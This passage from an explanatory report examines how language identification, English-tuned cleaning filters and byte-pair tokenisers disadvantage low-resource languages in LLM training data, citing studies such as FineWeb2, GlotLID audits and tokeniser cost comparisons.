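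Some of GlotLID's drop comes from the test itself. All languages count equally in the average, but Uzbek has 43,189 lines while Polish and Irish have one each. A few errors can push the score for a one-line language close to zero. Some lines also carry labels that overlap, such as "Arabic" and "Modern Standard Arabic", so a reasonable answer can count as wrong. In one published example of a GlotLID error, the volunteer labelled the sentence Uzbek and GlotLID labelled it Uyghur, but it appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters.

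The test also has a selection bias, which probably makes the tools look better than they are. Volunteers searching random web pages for, say, Luganda would hardly ever find any, so the team used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to pick pages likely to be in each language, and added text from an existing corpus that another classifier had sorted. Some volunteers ran out of pages to label because the tools had found so few. A page that all these tools missed could get into the test only by accident. CommonLID can therefore show how often tools mislabel text that at least one of them has recognised, but not how much text they all miss.

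General-purpose chatbots cannot yet replace dedicated tools such as GlotLID. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, on 15,000 texts sampled from their combined test sets. On African languages it had an F1 of 66.6, against 90.6 for GlotLID. On 76 languages that most of the tools cover, the two were almost level, with GPT-5 at 91.8 and GlotLID at 93.5. GlotLID had an advantage because it had trained on Bible text and the combined tests include Bible translations. Newer models may do better, but running any large language model over billions of pages would cost far more than running GlotLID.

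Results were better for GlotCC, a corpus that Kargaran and colleagues built from Common Crawl with GlotLID. They picked 653 of its languages at random and checked up to 20 pages in each. On average, 93% of the pages were in the right language, and in the median language all of them were.

This does not contradict CommonLID, because the GlotCC check covered whole pages that had already been through several filters, whereas CommonLID tests single lines, which are harder to label. The GlotCC check also measured only precision, so it did not count text that GlotLID had missed.

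The GlotCC check was also less strict than one by native speakers. The team checked their own corpus, often in languages they didn't know, by looking for clues such as language codes in web addresses, and left out languages they couldn't identify. They checked only 20 pages per language, so even a language with no errors in its sample could have an error rate of up to about 14%. Many of the corpora are also tiny, with a median of 14 documents. In languages with between 10 and 100 documents, 44% of the documents came from religious websites, which resemble GlotLID's training text and should be easy for it to identify.

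The GlotCC result is still far better than the 5.5% of 2020, and much of the improvement is probably real. GlotLID covers many more languages than the 2020 classifier, so it leaves out fewer related languages, and it has labels for junk.

### Text lost in getting cleaner labels

Developers can usually raise precision by filtering more strictly, but they lose correctly labelled text. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a neural classifier over the worst translation corpora, median precision rose from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%. In the Lingala corpus, precision rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter removed half of the correct sentences.

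HPLT 4.0 probably has the same trade-off between accurate labels and lost text, because it keeps text only where two classifiers, GlotLID and OpenLID-v3, agree on the language. In a test on three languages of Italy, Fedorova and colleagues found that requiring agreement raised precision from about 97% to 98.5% but removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On 110 web documents in Latin-script Serbian, the two classifiers agreed on the right label for only 4, while OpenLID-v3 by itself labelled 55 correctly.

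If English keeps nearly all its text and Venetian keeps 55%, the ratio of English to Venetian text becomes about 1.8 times as large. For Latin-script Serbian, which keeps less than 4%, the ratio becomes more than 25 times as large. These are small tests on languages the team chose because they are hard to tell apart, so most languages should lose much less.

Leaving mislabelled text in a dataset makes the gap between English and Lombard look smaller than it is. In samples from HPLT 3.0, about 13% of the Lombard text was really in Lombard, including boilerplate, compared with at least 99% of the English text. The ratio of English to Lombard text is therefore nearly 8 times what the official sizes suggest. Because the Lombard sample had only 100 examples, that multiple could be anywhere from about 5 to 14.

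A language can also lose text because the classifier doesn't cover it. Kargaran and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 1% of a crawl twice, once with GlotLID and once with a classifier that covers about 200 languages. The two classifiers disagreed on 260 pages with rare labels, and the researchers checked 20 of them. GlotLID alone was right on 13 of the 20, and the smaller classifier alone was right on 5. On 10 of the 13, the smaller classifier had found no usable label.

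Filters that remove pages with inconsistent labels cause another kind of loss. The GlotCC pipeline discards a page if at least 60% of its lines have a different label from the page as a whole. This removes a lot of junk, but also pages whose writers mix languages.

Classifiers that need less training text might reduce some of these losses. Meister and colleagues built one that learns each language separately, so developers can add a missing related language without retraining on the others. It labelled 69% of texts correctly when trained on five samples per language and 93% when trained on 50. It also raised F1 on closely related varieties from 0.53 to 0.72. These tests used prepared datasets, so they do not measure how much of a rare language's text the classifier would find in a crawl.

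## What do cleaning rules designed for English do to other languages?

Once text has a language label, developers clean it with rules they mostly worked out on English. A rule that removes junk in English can remove good writing in another language.

### The usual steps

The order varies between projects, but most cleaning involves six steps:

1. Text extraction takes the readable writing out of a page's code.
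2. Stop-word and length rules discard pages that don't look like prose. Stop words are very common words such as "the", and a page with none of them is probably a list or computer code.
3. Repetition rules discard pages that repeat the same lines or phrases.
4. Near-duplicate removal finds groups of almost identical pages and keeps one from each.
5. Blocklists discard pages that come from listed sites or contain listed words.
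6. Learned quality scores come from a small model trained to recognise good text. Developers keep the highest-scoring pages.

Errors in text extraction cause cleaning rules to remove more documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) repaired badly extracted text before applying the rules to its European Portuguese corpus, and 19% more documents in its test collection passed.

### Where English thresholds go wrong

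Many projects use rules from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. In the English pipeline of *FLUX* (2026), these rules require a page to have 50 to 100,000 words and an average word length of 3 to 10 characters.

A Chinese page can fail the word-length rule in two ways. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces treats a whole clause as one very long word. Software that splits Chinese correctly finds that most words have one or two characters, so the average falls below the rule's minimum of 3 characters.

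Greenlandic has the opposite problem, because it often puts into one word what English spreads over several. The first sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has 12 words averaging about 4 letters in English, and 7 words averaging about 16 letters in Greenlandic. A page written in that style would exceed the limit of 10 letters for average word length.

Punctuation rules designed for English also fail in other languages. Google's English corpus C4 left out lines that did not end in an English punctuation mark. *mT5* (2020) dropped this rule for the multilingual version, mC4, because many languages don't use those marks. Hindi, for example, traditionally ends a sentence with a vertical stroke. *mT5* instead required a page to have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. This rule also affects languages unevenly, since 200 Chinese characters hold far more content than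 200 English letters.

### Testing one step at a time

The FineWeb2 team tested cleaning steps on Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each step, they trained two otherwise identical small models in each language, one on text that had gone through the step and one on text that had not. They scored the models on 84 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score.

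Both models in a pair are trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them shows whether a cleaning step leaves better text, but not what a language loses by having less text. The final Swahili corpus has 570 million words, or roughly a billion tokens, so training a model on 29 billion tokens would repeat the corpus nearly 30 times.

One cleaning step discards pages whose language label is too uncertain, and a single cut-off for all languages removes far more from some than from others. *UniMax* (2023) raised the minimum confidence in mC4 from 0.7 to 0.95, which removed 6.1% of documents overall but 86% of the Welsh, 85% of the Sindhi and 84% of the Luxembourgish. The researchers read several hundred of the examples in some languages and found clearly fewer wrong labels than before, so much of the removed "Welsh" was probably not Welsh.

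The FineWeb2 team calculated a separate cut-off for each language from the confidence scores of its pages:

cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The cut-off is one standard deviation below the median score, limited to between 0.3 and 0.9. It is 0.88 for Arabic and 0.3 for Swahili. The team checked the formula by training models on text filtered at different cut-offs. The table shows some of the Swahili results.

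| Cut-off | Swahili text removed (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.8 |
| 0.098 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 0.186 | 50 | 10.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.2 | 10.9 |
| 0.544 | 70 | 11.6 |

The formula's cut-off discards almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili, yet a model trained on what remains does better than one trained on all of it. The best cut-off for Arabic removed only 5.4%. If all the discarded text had been good Swahili, filtering would have made the gap in usable text between Arabic and Swahili 2.6 times as large. The better scores suggest that much of the discarded text was junk or in other languages, but the experiment can't show how much.

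The formula picked a cut-off in the best range for seven of the nine languages, all except Chinese and Hindi. For Hindi it gave 0.68, which removes over 20% of the text. Models trained with cut-offs close to 0.68 scored slightly lower than a model trained without a cut-off.

### Adapting the rules to each language

The team split text into words using software for each language, or for a related language where none existed. They then trained 207 models to compare ways of setting the thresholds. English thresholds were unusable for two of the three groups of rules, because they removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language or removed nothing.

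For one of those groups, the best method was to set the threshold so that it removes the same fraction of reference text, usually the language's Wikipedia, as the English threshold removes from English. Averaged over the nine languages, the chosen methods ranked between 2.2 and 3.2, where 1 is best, compared with 6.2 to 7.0 for unfiltered text.

This approach depends on good reference text. At first, 2 terabytes of text was labeled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers, but most of it was English and German. The stop-word rule failed to remove this text because the Dagbani stop-word list contained English words. The team had built the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where people had pasted in untranslated English articles. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

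The next table shows how scores in the six languages with step-by-step results changed as the team added steps. In the last step, the team put back extra copies of some documents, because pages with a moderate number of copies on the web tended to be better than pages with one copy or thousands.

| Language | Language labels only | + duplicates removed | + quality rules | + some copies restored |
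|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |

Removing duplicates helped Russian and Turkish most and slightly lowered the scores for French and Thai, with no link to how much text a language has. The quality rules helped every language. Their average gain was larger in French, Russian and Chinese (2.6 points) than in the three languages with less text (1.5 points), mostly because of French. These results don't fit the idea that cleaning simply makes scarcity worse.

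FineWeb2 reports that the quality rules noticeably improved results in all nine languages. The evidence is most limited for Swahili and Telugu, the two low-resource languages, which were included in the 207 shorter runs but not in the step-by-step results.

Models trained on FineWeb2 beat models trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had built for that language alone did better still. Speakers can also set the cleaning thresholds, as they did for 13 languages in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), but this is hard to repeat for more than a thousand languages.

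### What is left after cleaning

Cleaning also has to deal with documents that language identification has assigned to the wrong language. For each language, the FineWeb2 team listed words that rarely occur in any other and counted documents containing none of them as contamination. Contamination exceeded 10% in about a third of some 1,900 corpora, and the team removed the documents without a listed word from those corpora.

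The lists were too strict for languages such as Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its words with English. The team therefore kept a document if its web address contained a clue such as "naija" or ".ng". Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Real text kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
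| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1 | 27.2 | 95.2 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8 | 4.1 | 88.6 |

The filter removed little real text but left a lot of mislabelled text in two of the three languages. FineWeb2 has 2.4 million documents labelled as Moroccan Arabic. If the 4.1% share of correct labels holds for all of them, only about 100,000 are in Moroccan Arabic.

The finished corpus covers 1,868 language-script pairs, so a language written in two scripts counts twice. Only 203 pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 1,320 pairs, about 70%, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

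For languages without a Wikipedia, the team also used GlotLID's training text to set the quality thresholds. GlotLID's reliance on Bible text probably tilts the selection further towards scripture, though the web may offer little else in many of these languages.

### What scripture and Wikipedia teach a model

A Bible translation is careful, consistent writing, so a model can learn a language's spelling, grammar and common words from it. Because the same verses exist in many languages, they can also help a model match words between languages. But a whole Bible has only about 800,000 words in English, far below the 5 million that Zamir and colleagues set as the upper limit for "extremely low-resource" languages. Many languages have only the New Testament, which is about a quarter of the whole Bible.

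A Bible translation has no words for a phone, a vaccine or an election, and hardly any examples of how people write to each other today. It contains little about the places where the language is spoken now. Since large models are also trained on the Bible in English, another translation probably helps them learn the language but adds few new facts.

Wikipedia covers more topics, but its small editions can contain little text written by people. Signoroni and Rychlý found that only 7% of their sample from the Lombard part of CulturaX was usable. The rest was boilerplate, nearly all of it short Wikipedia entries that bots wrote about towns and public transport stations. A model trained on these entries would mostly learn to reproduce their templates.

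Weak articles are common in other Wikipedia editions too. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied simple filters across Wikipedias and removed 29% of articles but only 12% of characters, so the removed articles were mostly short. The paper also tested a language classifier to find stray English, but dropped it because the classifier removed text in some Creoles and Pidgins.

### Junk that passes the rules: the Slovak audit

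Slovak, with about 5 million speakers, has far more text than most languages in FineWeb2. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the dataset's 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic faults. The agent wrote a rule to pick out each suspected fault, and a native speaker judged samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

The largest fault in the Slovak corpus was a content farm, a network of sites full of machine-generated pages. It supplied 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus's documents and 12.3% of its words. At its peak in early 2023, it made up 38.7% of the Slovak text from a single crawl. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from it defective.

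The farm passed the filters because its pages have very high language scores and no near-duplicates. When Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, 86.6% of the farm still passed, compared with 52% of the other documents, so the stricter thresholds would have raised the farm's share of the corpus.

The audit also found Czech text labeled as Slovak. FineWeb2's word lists might have caught some of it, but the team had used them only where contamination was above 10%, which excluded Slovak. The Czech text was a small problem, since each of the two rules for finding it matched less than 0.2% of documents.

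Together, the agent's seven rules would remove 6.1% of documents and 16.3% of words. These figures are upper limits because the speaker's judgements did not support one of the rules. The audit did not measure how the faults affect a model, and without a matching audit of English it can't show whether Slovak is worse off than English.

### Blocklists and learned quality scores

The blocklist for C4 began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). C4's builders dropped any page with a listed word, whatever the context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested this list and three other filters on English web text. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, 76.8% of those mentioning transgender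 people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they reviewed, although the team had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems gave different results. This is evidence that blocklists remove harmless English text about some groups, but it does not measure how much text they remove in smaller languages.

Learned quality scores can penalise a small language if they are based on one kind of writing. The filter for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) rates a page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in Somali Wikipedia, so it gives lower scores to genuine news stories with many Somali names.

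In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) applied an English quality standard to about 100 other languages. They machine-translated samples into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top 10% in each language.

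Keeping the same fraction of text in every language leaves the ratio between languages unchanged, and the remaining text was better. In models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average score rose from 0.529 with FineWeb2's rules alone to between 0.532 and 0.534. A version trained only on English did a little worse on a test of cultural knowledge, scoring 0.593 against 0.616.

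The network gave lower scores to text in languages outside its training data, even when the text was good. That does no harm when developers keep the best 10% of each language, but a single cut-off for all languages would remove too much text in the unfamiliar ones. Sabolčec and colleagues did not train models to test the effect of filtering on the smallest languages, where losing 90% of the text probably does more harm. A language with 10,000 documents would be left with 1,000.

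Other experiments also suggest caution about filtering. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), one classifier gave slightly worse results for Arabic than no filtering. In another comparison, keeping 56% of the text worked better than keeping 10% or 20%.

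## How does a tokeniser trained on uneven text split a rare language?

After cleaning, the text goes to the tokeniser, whose vocabulary usually has between 100,000 and 260,000 entries in recent models. A program builds the vocabulary from a large sample of text, and most entries go to strings that are common in the sample. A language that is rare in the sample gets few entries, so the tokeniser splits words in that language into small pieces.

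### Byte-pair encoding step by step

Most large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. In its simplest form, it builds a vocabulary in four steps:

1. Split every word in the sample into single characters, which are the first tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new token everywhere, and add it to the vocabulary.
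4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Developers fix the vocabulary size in advance, so all languages in the sample compete for the same limited number of merges. Suppose a sample has 20 words: "the" ten times, "water" six times, "man" three times, and "maji", the Swahili for water, once. The program can make eight merges. When pairs are equally frequent, it merges the one that comes first in this list.

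| Merge | Winning pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 10 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 10 | the |
| 3 | w + a | 6 | wa |
| 4 | wa + t | 6 | wat |
| 5 | wat + e | 6 | wate |
| 6 | wate + r | 6 | water |
| 7 | m + a | 4 | ma |
| 8 | ma + n | 3 | man |

The tokeniser splits any later text by applying these merges in the same order. "Water" becomes one token and "maji" becomes three (ma, j and i). Even the piece "ma" is in the vocabulary mainly because of the English word "man", which supplied three of its four occurrences. The Swahili word for milk, "maziwa", becomes ma, z, i and wa, and the piece "wa" comes from "water".

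If "maji" occurs seven times instead of once, eight merges make it a single token, but "water" now splits into wate and r, and "man" into ma and n. A real vocabulary has room for 100,000 merges or more, so giving some to Swahili would remove only the rarest English entries.

### Scripts that start from more bytes

Real tokenisers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any script, even one absent from the sample. But the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a character in most South and East Asian scripts and in Ethiopic, the script of Amharic.

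| Language | Word for water | Characters | Bytes per character | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | maji | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| English | water | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Amharic | ውሃ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Russian | вода | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Tamil | தண்ணீர் | 7 | 3 | 21 |

A word of 5 bytes needs 4 merges to become a single token, and a word of 21 bytes needs 20. Many of those merges are reusable, since joining the three bytes of a Tamil letter helps with every word that contains it. With a fair amount of Tamil in the sample, the tokeniser soon learns whole letters and then common words. With hardly any, the Tamil word for water can take up to 21 tokens. How finely a language is split therefore depends on both the number of merges its script requires and the number it gets from its share of the sample.

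Some languages in Latin script also need extra bytes. Yoruba marks tones with accents and some vowels with a dot below, so the word for "hand", ọwọ́, takes 9 bytes. Without the marks it would take 3.

Not every tokeniser has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes. In *TokEval* (2026), Meister describes three tokenisers trained only on English that lacked tokens for 32 bytes, because those bytes never occurred in the sample. The tokenisers silently deleted these bytes from any text they processed.

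### How many tokens the same text needs

To compare languages fairly, researchers count the tokens in translations of the same text. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, did this with GPT-4's 2023 tokeniser on 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, which covers about 200 languages. Sentences averaged 50 tokens in Latin script and 57 in simplified Chinese characters, but 357 in Burmese script, 342 in Ol Chiki (the script of Santali in India) and 334 in Odia, another Indian script. Odia text took 2.5 tokens per character, close to the three it would take if every character were split into its bytes, so the tokeniser had learned almost nothing about the script.

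OpenAI's next tokeniser, which it used from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is much better for some languages. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table gives each language's token count divided by the English count.

| Language | GPT-4's tokeniser | GPT-4o and GPT-5's tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.23 |
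| Kinyarwanda | 1.84 | 1.47 |
| Wolof | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

Hindi and Amharic both use three bytes per character, but Hindi's ratio fell by 72% and Amharic's by 32%. Hindi has far more text online, so it probably had a larger share of the newer sample. Kinyarwanda, which is much rarer on the web, still needs slightly fewer tokens than Hindi, because it uses plain Latin letters and can share pieces with other languages.

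Text in a script that uses three bytes per character can need nearly as few tokens as English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares nine tokenisers on Hindi. The ratio of Hindi to English tokens is 4.78 for GPT-4's tokeniser, 1.57 for GPT-4o's and 1.14 for the tokeniser of Sarvam-1, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Sarvam-1 has the smallest vocabulary of the nine, with 68,096 entries. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 has more than twice as many and a ratio of 4.43, so the vocabulary's contents matter more here than its size.

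Many studies report fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), English has a fertility of about 1.2, while Greek and Maltese are both near 3.1. Greek has plenty of text but uses two bytes per letter, whereas Maltese uses mostly one-byte letters but has little text.

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is a poor basis for comparing how many tokens languages need for the same content, because one word in a language such as Greenlandic can hold as much as several English words. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids it for this reason. Suppose a Zulu sentence has 15 words of 3 tokens each and its English translation has 25 words of 1.2 tokens each. Zulu then needs 45 tokens to English's 30, or 1.5 times as many, but its fertility is 2.5 times as high.

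Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, nevertheless treats the ratio of fertilities as a measure of the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median ratio across African languages is 1.88, but the ratio reaches 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. These figures may be too high for languages with long words, but the Amharic result is close to Câmara's, and the N'Ko figure is too large for word length to fully explain. N'Ko letters take only two bytes each, so much of the N'Ko ratio probably comes from how rare N'Ko text is.

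A language's token ratio to English can also improve because English text takes more tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that the new tokeniser could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. In a blog post titled *opus 4.7*, stas-in-ops (2026) tested the tokeniser and found 31% more tokens for English prose and no change for Russian, Arabic or Hindi. Hindi's ratio to English therefore fell by 24%.

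The same problem affects one of Câmara's main findings. The tokeniser of Tucano, a Brazilian model, gave lower ratios than six widely used tokenisers for 11 of 13 languages in Latin script, including Guarani and Quechua. Câmara concludes that a vocabulary built from Portuguese encodes these languages in fewer tokens. But with that tokeniser English needs about 1.6 times as many tokens as Portuguese, so the English baseline is unusually long, and the lower ratios don't establish that Guarani text takes fewer tokens. Câmara also founded a company that develops language models.

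### How much of the gap comes from scarcity

The clearest test of scarcity changes only the tokeniser's training text. Meister trained BPE tokenisers with about 128,000 entries, each on a different 10-gigabyte sample of text, then counted tokens in translated sentences in English and 30 other languages. Every sample except the English-only one also included mathematics and computer code. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens per sentence and rises towards 1 as the counts become more unequal.

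| Languages in the tokeniser's sample | Tokens per word | Tokens per sentence | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 9.57 | 77 | 0.269 |
| English and 5 large languages | 7.52 | 70 | 0.309 |
| English and 20 languages | 5.07 | 56 | 0.302 |
| English and 30 languages, in web proportions | 4.34 | 43 | 0.128 |
| English and 30 languages, equally weighted | 4.07 | 38 | 0.050 |

The averages per word are high partly because Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. Adding five large languages reduced the average number of tokens but increased inequality, since most of the benefit went to those five. Training on all 30 languages in web proportions more than halved the inequality, and giving them equal weight more than halved it again. A tokeniser trained on web proportions therefore leaves more inequality than necessary. A parity-aware tokeniser, which chooses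 merges to even out the counts, reduced the inequality to 0.017.

None of the 30 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, and even those with the least text, such as Tamil and Bengali, have far more than most languages. Even the equally weighted tokeniser has to split text in a language outside the 30 into single bytes and pieces it learned from other languages.

Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation for these gaps. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's tokeniser at the time needed up to five times as many tokens for the same text in Telugu and Georgian as in languages with Latin script. Low-resource languages in Latin script often had lower counts than better-resourced languages in other scripts.

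To separate the two causes, they trained new tokenisers on translations of the same text, with one language per script and the same number of sentences in each. They tried vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries and counted tokens in the training text itself, which should be the easiest case. The counts still differed between scripts at every vocabulary size. With a small vocabulary, most scripts needed many more tokens than Latin or Hangul, the Korean script.

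Arnett and colleagues trained a separate tokeniser for each language, so no merges were shared between languages. They trained about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages, each on 300 megabytes of text. Token counts for the same sentences still varied widely across languages at every vocabulary size.

They then looked for properties of the languages that could predict the counts. Similarity between the training text and the test sentences explained 24% of the variation, the length of the tokens 17%, and the share of spaces in the text 16%. Together the three explained 30%. To test the effect of similarity, they retrained the tokenisers for the seven languages with the highest counts on text that has an English translation. Counts fell by only about 1%, but this was a weak test because the new training text was not clearly more similar to the test sentences than the old.

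Most tokenisers never merge across spaces, so a language that uses many short words for a given meaning needs at least one token per word. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, the average token count fell and the counts for different languages moved closer together at every vocabulary size they tried.

Giving all languages a larger vocabulary reduced token counts but not the inequality between languages. Training a separate tokeniser for each language, using the vocabulary size it was estimated to need to reach the same token count as the others, cut the variance between languages to about 15% of what it was with equal sizes. The remaining gaps depended mostly on the length of the text and the number of bytes per character.

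The study covered only languages with at least 300 megabytes of text, which excludes most of the world's languages. Each tokeniser also handled only one language. Developers of a multilingual model would have to combine the separate vocabularies, which Arnett and colleagues suggest but did not try.

Feeding the model single bytes instead of using a vocabulary would not equalise languages either. Arnett and colleagues note that the same content takes 3.5 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English, and 3.9 times as many in Shan, another language of Myanmar.

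Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, translated 11 essays into several languages and ran ten tokenisers on them. They found no significant correlation between the number of characters per token and a language's share of Common Crawl, which is some evidence against a simple link between a language's scarcity and how finely tokenisers split it. But one Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several Latin letters, so counting characters could hide a link.

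Developers can't easily change a model's tokeniser after training, because the model has learned what each token means. Models built on it usually keep the same tokeniser. Sarvam-M, for example, builds on a model from the French company Mistral, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* gives it exactly the same ratios as Mistral's own model, including 1.79 for Hindi. A poor split can therefore affect a language for several generations of models.

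### What the extra tokens cost

Companies usually charge for using a model by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. Extra tokens therefore raise the price and the delay in the same proportion, apart from any fixed waiting time. They also use up the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once.

The next table applies Câmara's ratios for the tokeniser of GPT-4o and GPT-5 to an English sentence of 25 tokens. It uses GPT-4o's input price in May 2026, $2.50 per million tokens, and assumes the model writes 50 tokens per second. Output tokens usually cost several times more than input tokens.

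| Language | Tokens | Price to read a million such sentences | Time to write one | Sentences that fit in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | $63 | 0.5 seconds | 5,120 |
| Kinyarwanda | 37 | $92 | 0.7 seconds | 3,480 |
| Hindi | 38 | $96 | 0.8 seconds | 3,350 |
| Yoruba | 79 | $196 | 1.6 seconds | 1,630 |
| Amharic | 169 | $423 | 3.4 seconds | 760 |

One sentence costs a tiny fraction of a cent in any of these languages, so a person who asks a few questions a day would hardly notice the difference in price. It matters more to a clinic or a bank that handles millions of messages, and anyone would notice the wait for a long answer in Amharic.

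The ratios depend on the kind of text. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (August 2026), Roy, Roy and Patel audited programming help. They translated 120 short items for beginners, such as explanations of error messages, from English into five languages.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B | Context window on GPT-4o, in English terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 | 89,000 tokens |
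| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 | 82,000 tokens |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 | 74,000 tokens |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 | 61,000 tokens |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 54,000 tokens |

The last column shows how much English text matches the content of a full 128,000-token window. A Yoruba speaker can fit less than half as much of a lesson into GPT-4o's window as an English speaker. The extra charge for Yoruba is about 18 cents per thousand questions.

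Speakers checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations, so the other figures are less certain. The audit also kept error names and code in English, as programming teachers often do, which lowers the ratios. For the shortest Bengali phrases, the ratio was 1.65 overall but 2.11 for those written almost entirely in Bengali script.

A school with a poor internet connection or little money might prefer an open model it can run on its own computers. That avoids the charge per token but can make the delay worse, because Bengali needs about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on both open models in the audit, nearly three times the ratio on GPT-4o.

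Ahia and colleagues found in 2023 that long sequences could also leave too little room for useful context. ChatGPT could then handle 4,096 tokens, and most news articles in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one worked example of the task. Windows are now far larger, so this happens less often, but that doesn't settle whether longer sequences make a model less accurate. The researchers also compared token counts with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Languages whose main country ranked lower tended to need more tokens, so people who were least able to afford it often paid the most for the same content.

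## Does splitting words into more tokens lower accuracy?

Languages with little text usually need more tokens for the same content, so models cost more and run more slowly in them. The extra tokens might also make answers less accurate, because the model has to combine the fragments of a word to get its meaning. This is hard to test, because a language whose words are split into more tokens usually also has less training text, which could itself lower accuracy.

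### The correlation in African languages

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering five subjects in 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English, and 24 points lower than in French.

The team compared accuracy with fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for the ten models whose tokenisers they could examine. They fitted a straight line for each combination of model and subject, and accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50.

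The 50-out-of-50 result is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and only 12 were after correcting for multiple tests. Fertility explained up to 52% of the differences in accuracy between languages, but less than 10% in 14 of the 50 cases. The 50 results also come from the same few languages, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate experiments would be.

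The steepest slope was for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word went with a drop of 18.5 points. English has about 1.2 tokens per word, and Lundin and colleagues give 2.8 for Swahili. At that slope, Swahili should score about 30 points below English (1.6 × 18.5). The model's actual gap between English and the African average in this subject was 56.5 points. Even if the slope were entirely causal, tokenization would explain only about half of that gap.

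Lundin and colleagues also point out that languages with high fertility tend to have less training data, which can lower accuracy by itself. Scarcity could therefore produce all 50 downward slopes even if splitting words did no harm.

Two of the models tested, V3 and the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, share a base model and so split text in the same way. The gap between English and the African languages was 34.4 points for V3 and 22.9 for R1. Later training removed a third of the gap without any change to the tokeniser, although the tokeniser could still cause some of what remained.

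### Comparing languages with equal amounts of text

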